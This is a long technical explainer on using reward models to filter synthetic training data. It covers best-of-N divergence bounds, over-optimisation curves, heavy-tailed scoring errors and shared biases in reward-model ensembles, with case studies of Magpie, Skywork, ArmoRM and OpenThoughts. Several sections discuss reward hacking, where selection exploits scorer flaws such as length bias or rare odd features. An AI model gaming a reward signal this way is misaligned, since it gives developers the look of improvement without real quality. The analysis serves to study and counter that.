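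Keeping the highest scores across all prompts can change the average length of answers in the dataset even without any length bias within prompts. If high-scoring prompts tend to need long answers, the kept answers will be longer on average. Length bias within prompts can also exist when score and length are almost uncorrelated across the pooled data. Lamparth and colleagues tested a correction that brought the pooled correlation close to zero but left most of the reward models with negative correlations within prompts.

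### How far best-of-N can move the distribution

The length formula covers one feature at a time. A common measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over selected responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each response. It is zero if selection changes nothing.

For best-of-N, the divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

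using natural logarithms. To see why, rank all the responses the teacher might write by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-N makes a response at rank u about N × uᴺ⁻¹ times as likely as before. For N = 5, that is five times at the very top but only 0.31 times at the median. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the formula.

The bound is 0.81 for N = 5 and 3.17 for N = 64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be lower than this bound, which earlier papers often treated as the exact value. The divergence is lower when the teacher often gives the same response to a prompt, since choosing among identical responses changes nothing.

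Best-of-N also cannot make any response more than N times as likely, which limits the damage from a single round of filtering. If the teacher produces a certain odd response once in 1,000 attempts, that response can make up at most 1 in 200 of those selected by best-of-5.

The bound depends only on N, so it doesn't show whether the change is an improvement. A reward model that scored only length could move the distribution as far as a perfect one. The filter's own scores don't show improvement either, so a developer needs a different judge to find out whether filtering improved the data. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that a best-of-N response beats a fresh response from the same model with probability N/(N + 1), as scored by the reward model that selected it. That is 83% for N = 5 and 98% for N = 64, however poor the reward model.

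### Why quality can rise and then fall

In the simple model, quality keeps rising as N grows, but in practice it can rise and then fall, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. They then selected responses with a smaller model and checked how the gold model scored them.

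With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed this curve:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly errors overtake it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). It returns to zero at twice that distance, and beyond that point, selection is worse than picking a response at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

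The table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 in both cases:

| N | Divergence | d | Gain, β = 0.25 | Gain, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

The peak comes at about N = 150 with the lower β and at about N = 6 with the higher one. The first reward model would be safe at any N a developer is likely to use for distillation, but the second would already give worse results at N = 64 than at N = 5.

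In the experiments, β fell as reward models grew, and training them on more data also reduced over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues did not see the same benefit when they replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter teacher with a 6-billion-parameter one. Selection improved the larger teacher's responses less, and the gold score still peaked at almost the same divergence. These were GPT-3-era models, so the shape of the curve is more useful today than the exact values.

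Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. If the score is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected quality of a high-scoring response is a fixed fraction of its excess score:

quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

If quality and scoring error have equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. A higher score still always predicts higher quality.

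Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training pairs, so the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. The simple model can reproduce the fall if unusually long responses lose quality in proportion to the square of their extra length. The benefit of selection then grows with its strength, but the loss of quality grows roughly with the square of the strength. Since selection strength is about 1.3 × d for N between 5 and 1,000, the result is close to Gao and colleagues' curve.

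### When wrong answers get the highest scores

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under common conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as selection strengthens. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. So if it starts to fall after an initial rise, increasing N further will not help.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats selection on problems with checkable answers as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. When N is small, the average scores matter most, so selection helps if correct answers score higher on average. As N grows, the spread matters more, and if wrong answers' scores vary more, the top wrong answer eventually outscores the top correct one.

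If both sets of scores are normally distributed, this happens at roughly

N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

The Skywork V2 reward model built on Qwen3-8B gave correct answers to grade-school maths problems an average score of 6.4 (standard deviation 1.48) and wrong answers an average of 2.5 (standard deviation 2.74). With these figures, the formula gives an N of about 120. With the same model's figures for the harder MATH problems, it gives about 25,000. Both estimates are rough, because the inputs are averages over many problems and the formula doesn't account for how common correct answers are.

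Yano and colleagues tested the theory with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and teacher. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score and wrong answers had the larger spread, a combination that should eventually make selection fail. Yet with the same V2 model, overall accuracy rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192. For most problems, the point where accuracy starts to fall must therefore be beyond any practical N. On the subset where accuracy did eventually fall, it dropped from 16% to 5%. In another 11% of cases, wrong answers had the higher average score, so selection would tend to lower accuracy even at small N.

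Weaker reward models can fail much sooner. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used an older reward model, OASST, to select answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on grade-school maths peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on the maths problems also rose and then fell with two small Skywork V2 models of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters.

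Noisy labels can cause performance to start declining at values of N that developers use for distillation. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, and performance declined once N exceeded 16. An error rate of a quarter is close to the rate at which OpenAI's labellers disagreed with one another.

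Yu and colleagues reduced the decline by lowering the scores of unusual responses. They trained a small network on typical responses from the teacher to predict the reward model's internal features. When the network predicts poorly, the response is probably unusual, so they subtracted a penalty from its score. At N = 512, this raised accuracy on grade-school maths from 71.5% to 81.1%.

### Why rare, large errors are worse than ordinary noise

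Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. Suppose instead that a reward model scores most responses perfectly but gives 1% of them a huge undeserved bonus, perhaps for a strange phrase. The filter selects one of these responses whenever any appear among the N candidates, so they make up 5% of the selected data at N = 5, 47% at N = 64 and 99% at N = 500. They are otherwise ordinary, so strong selection loses most of its benefit.

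In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold further and further. They assumed that a response's score is its quality plus an error independent of that quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept responses grows without limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality falls back to that of unfiltered data.

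When a reward model's errors are light-tailed, a very high score usually requires both high quality and a lucky error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a single enormous error is a more likely cause, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

Evidence on actual reward models is somewhat reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. However, a sample of that size could miss very rare errors, and light tails don't guarantee that selection helps when errors depend on quality. In one of their counterexamples, quality is normally distributed and the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but its scores for middling responses have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. As the threshold rises, middling responses with large errors come to outnumber the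 good ones among those kept, and the benefit of selection again disappears. Similarly, the wrong answers in Yano and colleagues' paper get the highest scores because their scores vary more than those of correct answers.

When developers do not trust the highest scores, they can favor high-scoring responses less strongly. Soft best-of-N, for example, chooses responses at random but gives higher-scoring ones a greater chance. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how strongly to favor high scores based on each prompt's score distribution. It also recommends favoring them less when the tail is heavy, but it uses "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many responses score close to a fixed maximum.

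### Why averaging reward models does not remove shared errors

Another common idea is to score each response with several reward models and average the results. This reduces errors that differ from model to model but leaves the ones they share. If each model's error has variance v and any two models' errors have a correlation of c, the average of K models has an error variance of

v × [c + (1 − c)/K]

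With c = 0.5, five models reduce the error variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%.

Averaging can even increase the effect of a shared bias. Take several reward models with the same length bias of b = 0.5, each with its own independent noise of variance 1. Best-of-5 then gives:

| Scorer | Quality shift | Length shift |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.78 | 0.39 |
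| Average of five | 0.97 | 0.48 |

Averaging the reward models' scores reduces noise, so selection more strongly favors whatever the models all reward, including length. Disagreement among the models would not reveal the length bias, because they all give longer responses the same bonus.

Averaging scores from different reward models can help if their biases differ. A model that favours long answers may offset one that penalises them, and Fein and colleagues found both kinds. But many open reward models share base models or training data, and Gao and colleagues warn of substantial correlation between reward models. Combining models with different origins, or adding an answer checker, is therefore more promising than adding near-copies of the same model.

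### One round, repeated rounds and reinforcement learning

A single round of best-of-N has a fixed limit, but repeated rounds compound. Suppose a student learns to reproduce the selected responses exactly, then acts as the teacher for the next round with the same reward model. If each round keeps the best of five responses, the second round chooses among five that were each already the best of five, which is equivalent to best-of-25. A third round is equivalent to best-of-125.

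| Rounds of best-of-5 | Equivalent N | Length shift, b = 0.5 | Share with an odd feature that always wins, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.52 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 3 | 125 | 1.16 | 72% |

Real students learn imperfectly, so the actual figures will differ. But the last column shows how a feature such as the emoji in Dong and colleagues' early run can spread within a few rounds.

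Training a new reward model on fresh human labels between rounds should help. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. For the same total distance d, splitting the training into k rounds would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. Fresh labels would reduce the errors that appear when responses become unusual, but not the loss from ordinary noise.

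Reinforcement learning has no limit like the one N sets in best-of-N, so a response that was once extremely rare can become common. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, but its best gold score was higher. The greater risk is that a developer continues training past that peak.

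Pairing the best and worst filtered responses as preference data adds further pressure, because it selects at both ends of the score range. With b = 0.5 and N = 16, the chosen response is on average 1.58 standard deviations longer than the rejected one, twice the shift from best-of-16 alone. DPO then trains the student on that contrast. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, although they use no separate reward model during training. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and adding a length correction did not stop the over-optimisation.

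## What published data pipelines report about their filters

Reports on real pipelines usually give the selection rule and the student's benchmark scores, but those scores also depend on the prompts, the teacher and the amount of data. To isolate the filter's effect, a developer would also need to train a student on an unfiltered sample of the same size from the same pool of responses. Most reports don't include this comparison.

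In the best-documented case, ArmoRM helped label the Magpie dataset, and the Skywork reward models were trained on those labels.

### Magpie's two reward filters

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found a cheap way to collect prompts. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The researchers gave Llama 3 chat models only the marker, and the models wrote plausible user messages and then answered them. The 8-billion-parameter (8B) model produced 3 million conversations and the 70B model 1 million.

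Each prompt in the SFT data had only one response, so best-of-N selection was impossible. Xu and colleagues scored the responses with FsfairX, the reward model that ArmoRM extends. Their main filter for the 70B model's data removed repeated prompts, poorly written prompts, and responses that scored −12 or less. It then kept the 300,000 longest remaining responses. The score threshold was meant to catch failures such as refusals and endless repetition. The last step favours long responses by design, whether or not FsfairX has a length bias.

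The filter for the 8B model's data kept a response only if it scored higher than an answer to the same prompt from the Llama 3 base model, which has had no chat training. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the arbitrary constant included in every score for that prompt, which an ordinary threshold cannot do.

Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM in the next stage, to build preference data. They chose a smaller set of good prompts and sampled five responses to each at a temperature of 0.8. They then paired the responses with the highest and lowest ArmoRM scores for each prompt, which produced 100,000 pairs from each teacher.

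They then trained students from the Llama 3 8B base model. The win rates in the table come from AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares each student's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for differences in answer length. Arena-Hard is a similar test with 500 difficult prompts.

| Training data | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
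| 8B teacher, 300,000 unfiltered | 22.0 | 21.7 | 15.8 |
| 8B teacher, 300,000 filtered | 22.7 | 24.0 | 14.9 |
| 70B teacher, 300,000 unfiltered | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.9 |
| 70B teacher, 300,000 filtered | 25.1 | 29.5 | 18.9 |
| 8B teacher, filtered, then DPO on ArmoRM pairs | 45.5 | 50.4 | 35.9 |
| 70B teacher, filtered, then DPO on ArmoRM pairs | 50.1 | 53.5 | 35.7 |

The SFT rows do include a comparison with an unfiltered dataset of the same size. Filtering clearly helped with the 70B teacher's data but made little difference with the 8B teacher's. The comparison cannot isolate the reward model's effect, because the filters also selected for better prompts and longer answers. With the 70B teacher, the ordinary win rate rose by 7.3 points but the length-controlled win rate rose by only 3.4, so much of the apparent gain probably came from length.

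Xu and colleagues also tried five other filters on the 70B model's data. All of them beat the unfiltered sample by similar amounts. Two of these filters differed only in the reward rule. The one with a fixed threshold of −12 gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.2, and the one that compared each response with the base model's answer gave 24.2, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

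The gains from DPO are far larger, but Xu and colleagues did not compare ArmoRM's pairs with pairs chosen another way. Their results measure the combined effect of the whole stage, including the extra training and the contrast between good and bad responses. A useful control would be to train a student on pairs drawn from the same five responses, with the longest labelled as chosen and the shortest as rejected. If that student did nearly as well, ArmoRM's quality scores would account for little of the gain.

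The Magpie-Align page for one of the project's later models lists another use of ArmoRM. The project trained that model with DPO on a separate public dataset, in which ArmoRM had labelled responses to UltraFeedback prompts.

### When an 8B model outscored 70B models

In 2024, Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI considered 378,000 pairs for training the company's first reward models, and about 93% of them came from Magpie datasets. To reduce that share, they gave each Magpie pair the average of ArmoRM's scores for its two responses. They kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the programming pairs and the top 10% of the rest. This pooled selection depends on comparing scores across prompts. It also favours pairs in which both responses score well over pairs with a wide gap between the two scores.

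ArmoRM often scored responses from Llama 3 8B higher than responses from Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Liu and colleagues suspected a rating bias: ArmoRM might rate larger models' responses poorly because they differ from its training data. They subtracted 0.1 from every score in the 8B model's dataset and 0.05 from every score in the Llama 3 70B dataset, which put the datasets in the order the researchers expected.

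| Teacher | Pairs available | Subtracted | Pairs kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50,000 | 0 | 27,785 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98,000 | 0 | 29,682 | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98,000 | 0.05 | 2,030 | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98,000 | 0.1 | 42 | 0.04% |

These small offsets matter because ArmoRM's average gap between a better and a worse response was never more than 0.1 in Nadaf's tests. After the subtraction, almost none of the 8B model's data remained in the training set.

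Liu and colleagues say the adjustment worked well in practice but that they did not look for the best offsets. They also published no comparison with and without the offsets. The final selection did slightly better on RewardBench than the full 378,000 pairs, but that difference reflects all the selection steps together, including the offsets.

The adjustment could not correct ArmoRM's labels either, because subtracting the same amount from both responses in a pair leaves their order unchanged. It changed which teachers' pairs entered the dataset, but each remaining pair kept ArmoRM's label, so any bias ArmoRM has towards a feature of style would remain too.

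### Was it bias, or were the smaller model's answers as good?

The 8B model's answers may sometimes have deserved their scores. Many Magpie prompts are ordinary requests for information or advice, and a larger model can't do much better on easy questions.

The 8B model could also have scored higher just because it wrote prompts that tend to get high scores. Each Magpie teacher answered prompts that it had written, so the score distributions compare answers to different questions. Xu and colleagues found that some of the 70B model's prompts were harder and that more of them asked for creative writing. ArmoRM's gate also weights its ratings differently depending on the prompt.

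A developer could tell these explanations apart by giving all the teachers the same prompts, scoring the answers with ArmoRM, and having people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. For mathematics and programming, an answer checker could replace the people.

| Explanation | ArmoRM's scores on shared prompts | Independent grades on shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM is biased | 8B model scores higher | 70B models do better |
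| The 8B model's answers are as good | Similar, or 8B model scores higher | Similar, or 8B model does better |
| The 8B model wrote higher-scoring prompts | The 8B model's advantage disappears | 70B models do as well or better |

More than one explanation could be true. For example, the 8B model might match the others on advice but not on proofs, so the results should be split by task.

The evidence is indirect, but it doesn't support discarding nearly all of the 8B model's data. In Magpie's unfiltered comparison, which used 300,000 conversations from each teacher, students of the 8B and 70B models performed almost equally well, and the length-controlled win rate was slightly higher for the 8B data. Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that the 70B data consistently produced better students.

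Student results depend on more than answer quality, though. When Xu and colleagues kept the 8B model's prompts but had Qwen2-7B write the answers, the student's length-controlled win rate fell from 22.7 to 15.0. They considered Qwen2-7B about as strong as the Llama model or slightly weaker. A Llama student may learn more easily from a Llama teacher.

For the 2025 paper on Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of many public preference datasets. Across seven benchmarks, the reward models averaged 66.8 when trained on the 8B model's Magpie pairs, 66.2 on Llama 3 70B's and 67.0 on Llama 3.1 70B's. The one trained on the pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, which Liu and colleagues had favoured most in 2024, averaged only 55.5. A stronger teacher therefore does not guarantee more useful preference pairs. The datasets also differ in prompts and size, so these scores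 don't show which teacher wrote better answers.

### How ArmoRM's labels trained the Skywork models

The first Skywork training set had 81,973 pairs. ArmoRM labelled 59,539 of them (73%), people labelled 17%, and GPT-4 labelled the remaining 10%. ArmoRM also did much of the selection, because its scores determined which Magpie pairs entered the set.

Removing the Magpie pairs that overlapped with RewardBench left about 77,000 pairs in v0.2, and roughly 70% of them still had labels from ArmoRM.

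About half of the selected Magpie pairs were math problems, for which ArmoRM chose between solutions without checking the answers. Its low score on PPE Correctness shows how unreliable such choices can be. Its Magpie labels were probably better than that score suggests, because each pair contained the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses, which differ more than a typical pair. Still, some "chosen" solutions were very likely wrong, and the Skywork models learned to score them above the rejected ones.

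It is harder to show that the Skywork models inherited particular faults from ArmoRM. Their PPE Correctness scores are close to ArmoRM's, but so are those of other reward models of that period. For example, InternLM2-20B-Reward, whose developers used a private collection of 2.4 million pairs, scores 63.0. The v0.2 Skywork models also do worse than ArmoRM on RM-Bench's hard pairs, so copying ArmoRM cannot fully explain their errors. A direct test would be to relabel the 59,539 pairs using another method, retrain the same model and compare the errors.

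Liu and colleagues filtered the safety data differently. They first trained an early version of their reward model on the other datasets. When they added all the adversarial safety pairs, in which prompts try to trick a model into misbehaving, the reward model's general accuracy fell by more than its safety improved. They then kept only the adversarial pairs that the early version had ranked correctly. This raised safety scores with almost no loss of general accuracy, but it also removed the pairs that the early version got wrong. A filter like this can preserve errors in the next model, because it discards the examples that might correct them.

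### What Skywork-Reward-V2 changed

Liu and colleagues started V2 from the v0.2 pairs but had the old labels rechecked. People checked part of the set, and language models checked the rest.

In an experiment at this first stage, a reward model trained on the original labels averaged 70.0 across benchmarks. Removing the pairs that failed the checks raised the average to 71.0, and keeping them with their labels swapped raised it to 73.0. Many of the original labels on those pairs were probably wrong, because swapping them should have made little difference if the pairs had merely been close calls. Liu and colleagues don't say how many of those errors came from ArmoRM.

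Human involvement made a difference. When a reward model and language models checked the pairs without human guidance, removing the bad pairs again gave 71.0, but swapping their labels gave only 70.5. An automatic check may be accurate enough to decide which examples to drop but not to relabel them.

V2 still filtered most of its data with reward models, but they were more reliable. When the "gold" model, which was trained on human-checked pairs, kept a pair's label, people agreed 84% of the time, compared with 72% for the older 27B Skywork model. Combining the older 8B and 27B models gave 71%, no better than the 27B model alone. This fits the theory that the two models share errors, because both learned from the same pairs.

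ArmoRM therefore still influences V2, but much less than it influenced the first generation. The old pairs are a tiny part of the 26 million in V2's final training set, and ArmoRM's judgements go through new checks before they reach the V2 models. Developers who filter with the first-generation Skywork models still rely largely on ArmoRM's labels.

### From learned scores to checkers and written standards

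Large developers relied heavily on learned scores in 2024. For Llama 3, Meta used a reward model to pick the best of several responses, then graded its training examples with both the reward model and a Llama 3 judge. An example counted as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or the judge gave it the maximum score. The two methods often disagreed, and in Meta's internal test, accepting examples that met either criterion recovered the most good data.

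The same year, NVIDIA used its reward model for Nemotron-4 340B both to remove synthetic conversations that scored below a threshold and to rank responses for preference pairs. It had first used an LLM judge for ranking, but switched after finding the reward model much more accurate on difficult chat comparisons.

In deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, OpenAI filtered safety data against written safety policies. A model wrote its reasoning and answer with the relevant policy in its prompt, and a judge that also had the policy graded the result. The student then trained on the highly graded examples without the policy in the prompt. The written policy makes the filter's standard explicit, although the judge can still misread it.

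For reasoning data, developers have increasingly used answer checkers. DeepSeek kept only correct responses when it collected the reasoning examples for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and it used the resulting dataset to train smaller students. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Libra*, also kept only correct responses when they used DeepSeek-R1 to write reasoning data. They were building a reward model, and for general tasks they left DeepSeek-R1's responses unfiltered so that no existing reward model would influence the training.

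A benchmark by Zhou and colleagues shows why a developer might avoid learned scores on hard problems. It contains 3,740 solutions to difficult mathematics problems, half of them correct, written by five reasoning models. For ordinary reward models, the researchers searched for the score threshold that best separated correct solutions from incorrect ones, which is close to what a threshold filter does. Models that did not reason before judging, including these reward models, were right 55% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models that reasoned first were right 74% to 79% of the time, excluding the new ones the researchers trained for the task. Checking solutions against a known answer avoids most of these errors.

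When a task has no answer to check, developers often use LLM judges with written criteria. For Kimi K2 in 2025, Moonshot AI kept examples of tool use only if a judge found that they met the task's rubric. *FineInstructions* keeps only instruction-answer pairs that its judge grades at least 4 out of 5, and reserves the top grade for answers without vague, repetitive or unnecessary content. The judge also removes badly filled prompt templates and answers that the source document does not support. The paper's main experiments compare students trained on the finished data with students trained on the original documents or on other synthetic versions, so they measure the effect of the whole pipeline rather than the judge's contribution.

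Some pipelines still use learned scores. *BEACON* used a Skywork model to build preference pairs in 2025, and V2 depended on reward-model filtering. Several methods therefore coexist, but these examples don't show how common each one is. The clearest shift away from learned scores is in reasoning data, where known answers make them less necessary.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did report a direct comparison for a small pipeline in *LLMSR@XLLM25*. They had only 24 labelled examples for a competition on breaking logical arguments into steps. GPT-4o wrote more, and 1,940 remained after a program removed badly formatted ones. They then scored each example with a 3B reward model, once with similar worked examples in the prompt and once without, and kept those whose average score was above zero.

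The filter kept 1,346 of the 1,940 examples. Students trained on them with the same settings did better on all four measures than students trained on the full set. The score for identifying the conditions in a question rose from 56.9 to 66.7, and the score for valid reasoning rose from 5.2 to 9.0. The filtered set was about 30% smaller, so extra data cannot explain the gain. However, Yuan and colleagues did not train on a random sample of 1,346 examples or report repeated runs, and the higher reasoning score is still very low.

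## Fine-tuning experiments on whether filtered responses train better students

Most pipeline reports don't compare students trained on differently selected responses from the same pool. Some of the Magpie researchers made this comparison using ArmoRM, and their test is still one of the cleanest available.

### The best, a random one and the worst of five

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model write five responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8. They scored the responses with ArmoRM and trained students on the highest-scoring response, the lowest-scoring one or an ordinary random sample. For another dataset, they used greedy decoding, in which the teacher always picks its most likely next token.

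Each student's result is the average of its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate on Arena-Hard:

| Training response | 4B student (Llama-3.1-Minitron) | 3B student (Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring of five | 13.92 | 17.42 |
| Random sample | 13.76 | 16.77 |
| Greedy decoding | 13.57 | 16.59 |
| Lowest-scoring of five | 12.01 | 15.14 |

Choosing the best response instead of a random one raised the 4B student's score by 0.17 points and the 3B student's by 0.65. Choosing the worst response lowered their scores by 1.75 and 1.63 points. The gain and the loss would be about the same size if response quality followed a bell curve and the student's results rose steadily with quality.

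One likely reason for the difference is that most of a good teacher's responses are similar in quality, while a few are much worse. Suppose it writes four sound answers with a quality of 8 out of 10 and one that breaks off halfway, with a quality of 3. A random choice averages 7, so picking the best gains 1 point and picking the worst loses 4. Dropping the broken answer and choosing at random from the other four would do as well as picking the best.

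Reward models are also least reliable when two responses are close in quality. A filter might therefore reliably rank broken answers last but order the rest almost at random. Xu and colleagues tested neither explanation, but human grades for the best, random and worst responses would help distinguish them.

Noise could account for the whole gain from choosing the best responses. In a separate check, the researchers trained the 4B student on four random samples of 80,000 prompts, and the results ranged from 12.52 to 13.43, with a standard deviation of 0.375. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.53. The 4B student's gain is a third of that standard deviation, and the 3B student's is about 1.2 standard deviations, assuming its results vary by a similar amount. Both losses from choosing the worst responses are more than three standard deviations, so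 they are much harder to attribute to chance.

This estimate of the noise is rough because it comes from only four runs, and those runs used different prompts, whereas the best and random datasets shared the same prompts. Repeating the main comparison several times would give a more reliable estimate. The experiment is good evidence for removing the worst responses, but only weak evidence for generating five responses and keeping the best.

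### Using reward scores to choose a teacher

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could identify the best teacher before any training. They had 19 open models answer the same 100,000 prompts and trained five small students on each model's answers. (A twentieth teacher, GPT-4, appeared only in a separate comparison.) For each student, they ranked the teachers by the student's results and compared that ranking with several predictions:

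| Predictor | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ArmoRM's average score | 0.57 |
| Average response length | 0.59 |
| First Skywork model, 8B | 0.80 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 0.84 |
| First Skywork model, 27B | 0.87 |
| Compatibility-adjusted reward | 0.89 |

Filtering with ArmoRM did no better than filtering by token count. Instruction-following difficulty, a score that needs no reward model, did better than the smaller Skywork model. This score divides how hard the response is for the untrained student to predict with the prompt by how hard it is to predict without the prompt.

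Compatibility-adjusted reward combines a reward model's view of quality with a measure of how well the responses fit the student:

compatibility-adjusted reward = average reward / (1 + β × average loss)

The average loss is the student's ordinary SFT loss on the responses before training. A low loss means that the student already assigns the responses fairly high probability. Xu and colleagues set β to 3 and used the larger Skywork model's scores. Suppose teacher A has an average reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5, and teacher B has a reward of 12 and a loss of 0.8. A's adjusted reward is 10/2.5 = 4.0 and B's is 12/3.4 = 3.5, so A ranks above B despite its lower reward.

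The formula depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary. If we subtract 8 from both rewards, A gets 2/2.5 = 0.8 and B gets 4/3.4 = 1.2, so the preference reverses. With negative rewards, a higher loss would raise the ratio. A developer who applies the formula to another reward model would need to check its scale first.

The adjustment itself added little. With the larger Skywork model, it raised the average correlation from 0.87 to 0.89, mostly because of one student. With the smaller one, it lowered the average in Xu and colleagues' figures from 0.804 to 0.798, although it helped with three of the five students. They nevertheless say that the adjusted score did better than the reward alone with that model.

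These correlations measure how well reward models rank teachers. Averaging scores over 100,000 prompts cancels most of the errors on individual responses and leaves consistent differences between teachers, such as length or writing style. Best-of-N selection instead compares individual responses to the same prompt, usually from a single teacher. A reward model could be good at either task and poor at the other. ArmoRM, for example, ranked teachers poorly but separated the worst of Gemma's five responses from the rest.

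The shared prompts also help to explain why ArmoRM gave Llama 3 8B higher scores than larger Llama models in the data that Liu and colleagues scored for Skywork, where each teacher had answered its own prompts. When all the teachers answered the same prompts, average rewards rose with model size in every family except Phi-3, and all five students did better with Llama 3 70B's answers than with the 8B model's. This suggests that the 8B model's high scores in the Skywork data came mainly from the prompts it wrote. The shared-prompt test also differed in using one greedy response per prompt, but it gives little support to the idea that ArmoRM is biased against larger models.

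However, larger teachers did not always produce better students. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for most students, and Llama 3.1 70B generally beat the 405B version. Xu and colleagues compare the larger models' answers to a university textbook in a primary school. The 2025 OpenThoughts experiments showed a similar result on tests with checkable answers, so an LLM judge's preferences cannot fully explain it.

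### Answer filters for reasoning data

OpenThoughts is a project to build open datasets for training reasoning models. Its paper, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), describes more than 1,000 experiments that changed one step of the pipeline at a time. For each dataset, the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, usually on 31,600 examples with answers from DeepSeek-R1, and averaged its results on eight mathematics, programming and science benchmarks.

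To compare answer filters fairly, the researchers generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter and drew 31,600 examples from what remained. They also trained on all 63,200 answers. The results for the mathematics data were:

| Filter | All eight benchmarks | Mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (63,200 answers) | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random selection | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Keeping the shortest answers | 41.1 | 63.7 |
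| Removing non-English answers | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Verification by a GPT model | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| Removing long paragraphs | 38.0 | 64.5 |

No filter beat random selection. The standard errors on the overall averages are about 0.4 or 0.5, so the first four results are too close to tell apart. Verification scored 1.6 points lower than random selection, about two and a half times the standard error of that difference.

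Checking answers made the student worse, possibly because answers to difficult questions fail the check more often, leaving easier examples. Wrong answers can also contain many useful steps, which the check discards. Guha and colleagues did not establish the cause.

The best filter for programming answers was a simple text classifier trained to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's. For science, keeping the longest answers worked best. But training on all the answers gave similar results in every subject, so the researchers dropped answer filtering from their final pipeline.

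These mathematics filters were simple rules or checks by a GPT model, not learned reward models such as ArmoRM, so the experiment can't show that a reward model would fail too. But it does show that a plausible quality check can fail to improve the student, and that a filter needs to beat random selection to be worth using. The result also depends on the teacher, because DeepSeek-R1 probably made fewer gross errors on these questions than a weaker model would, leaving less for a filter to remove.

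Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMMReasoner*, found much the same for questions about images. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers from a much larger Qwen model. The student averaged 55.2 on three visual mathematics benchmarks with no further filter, 54.2 after they removed very short answers and 51.3 after they filtered by difficulty. They attribute the lower scores to the loss of variety in the answers.

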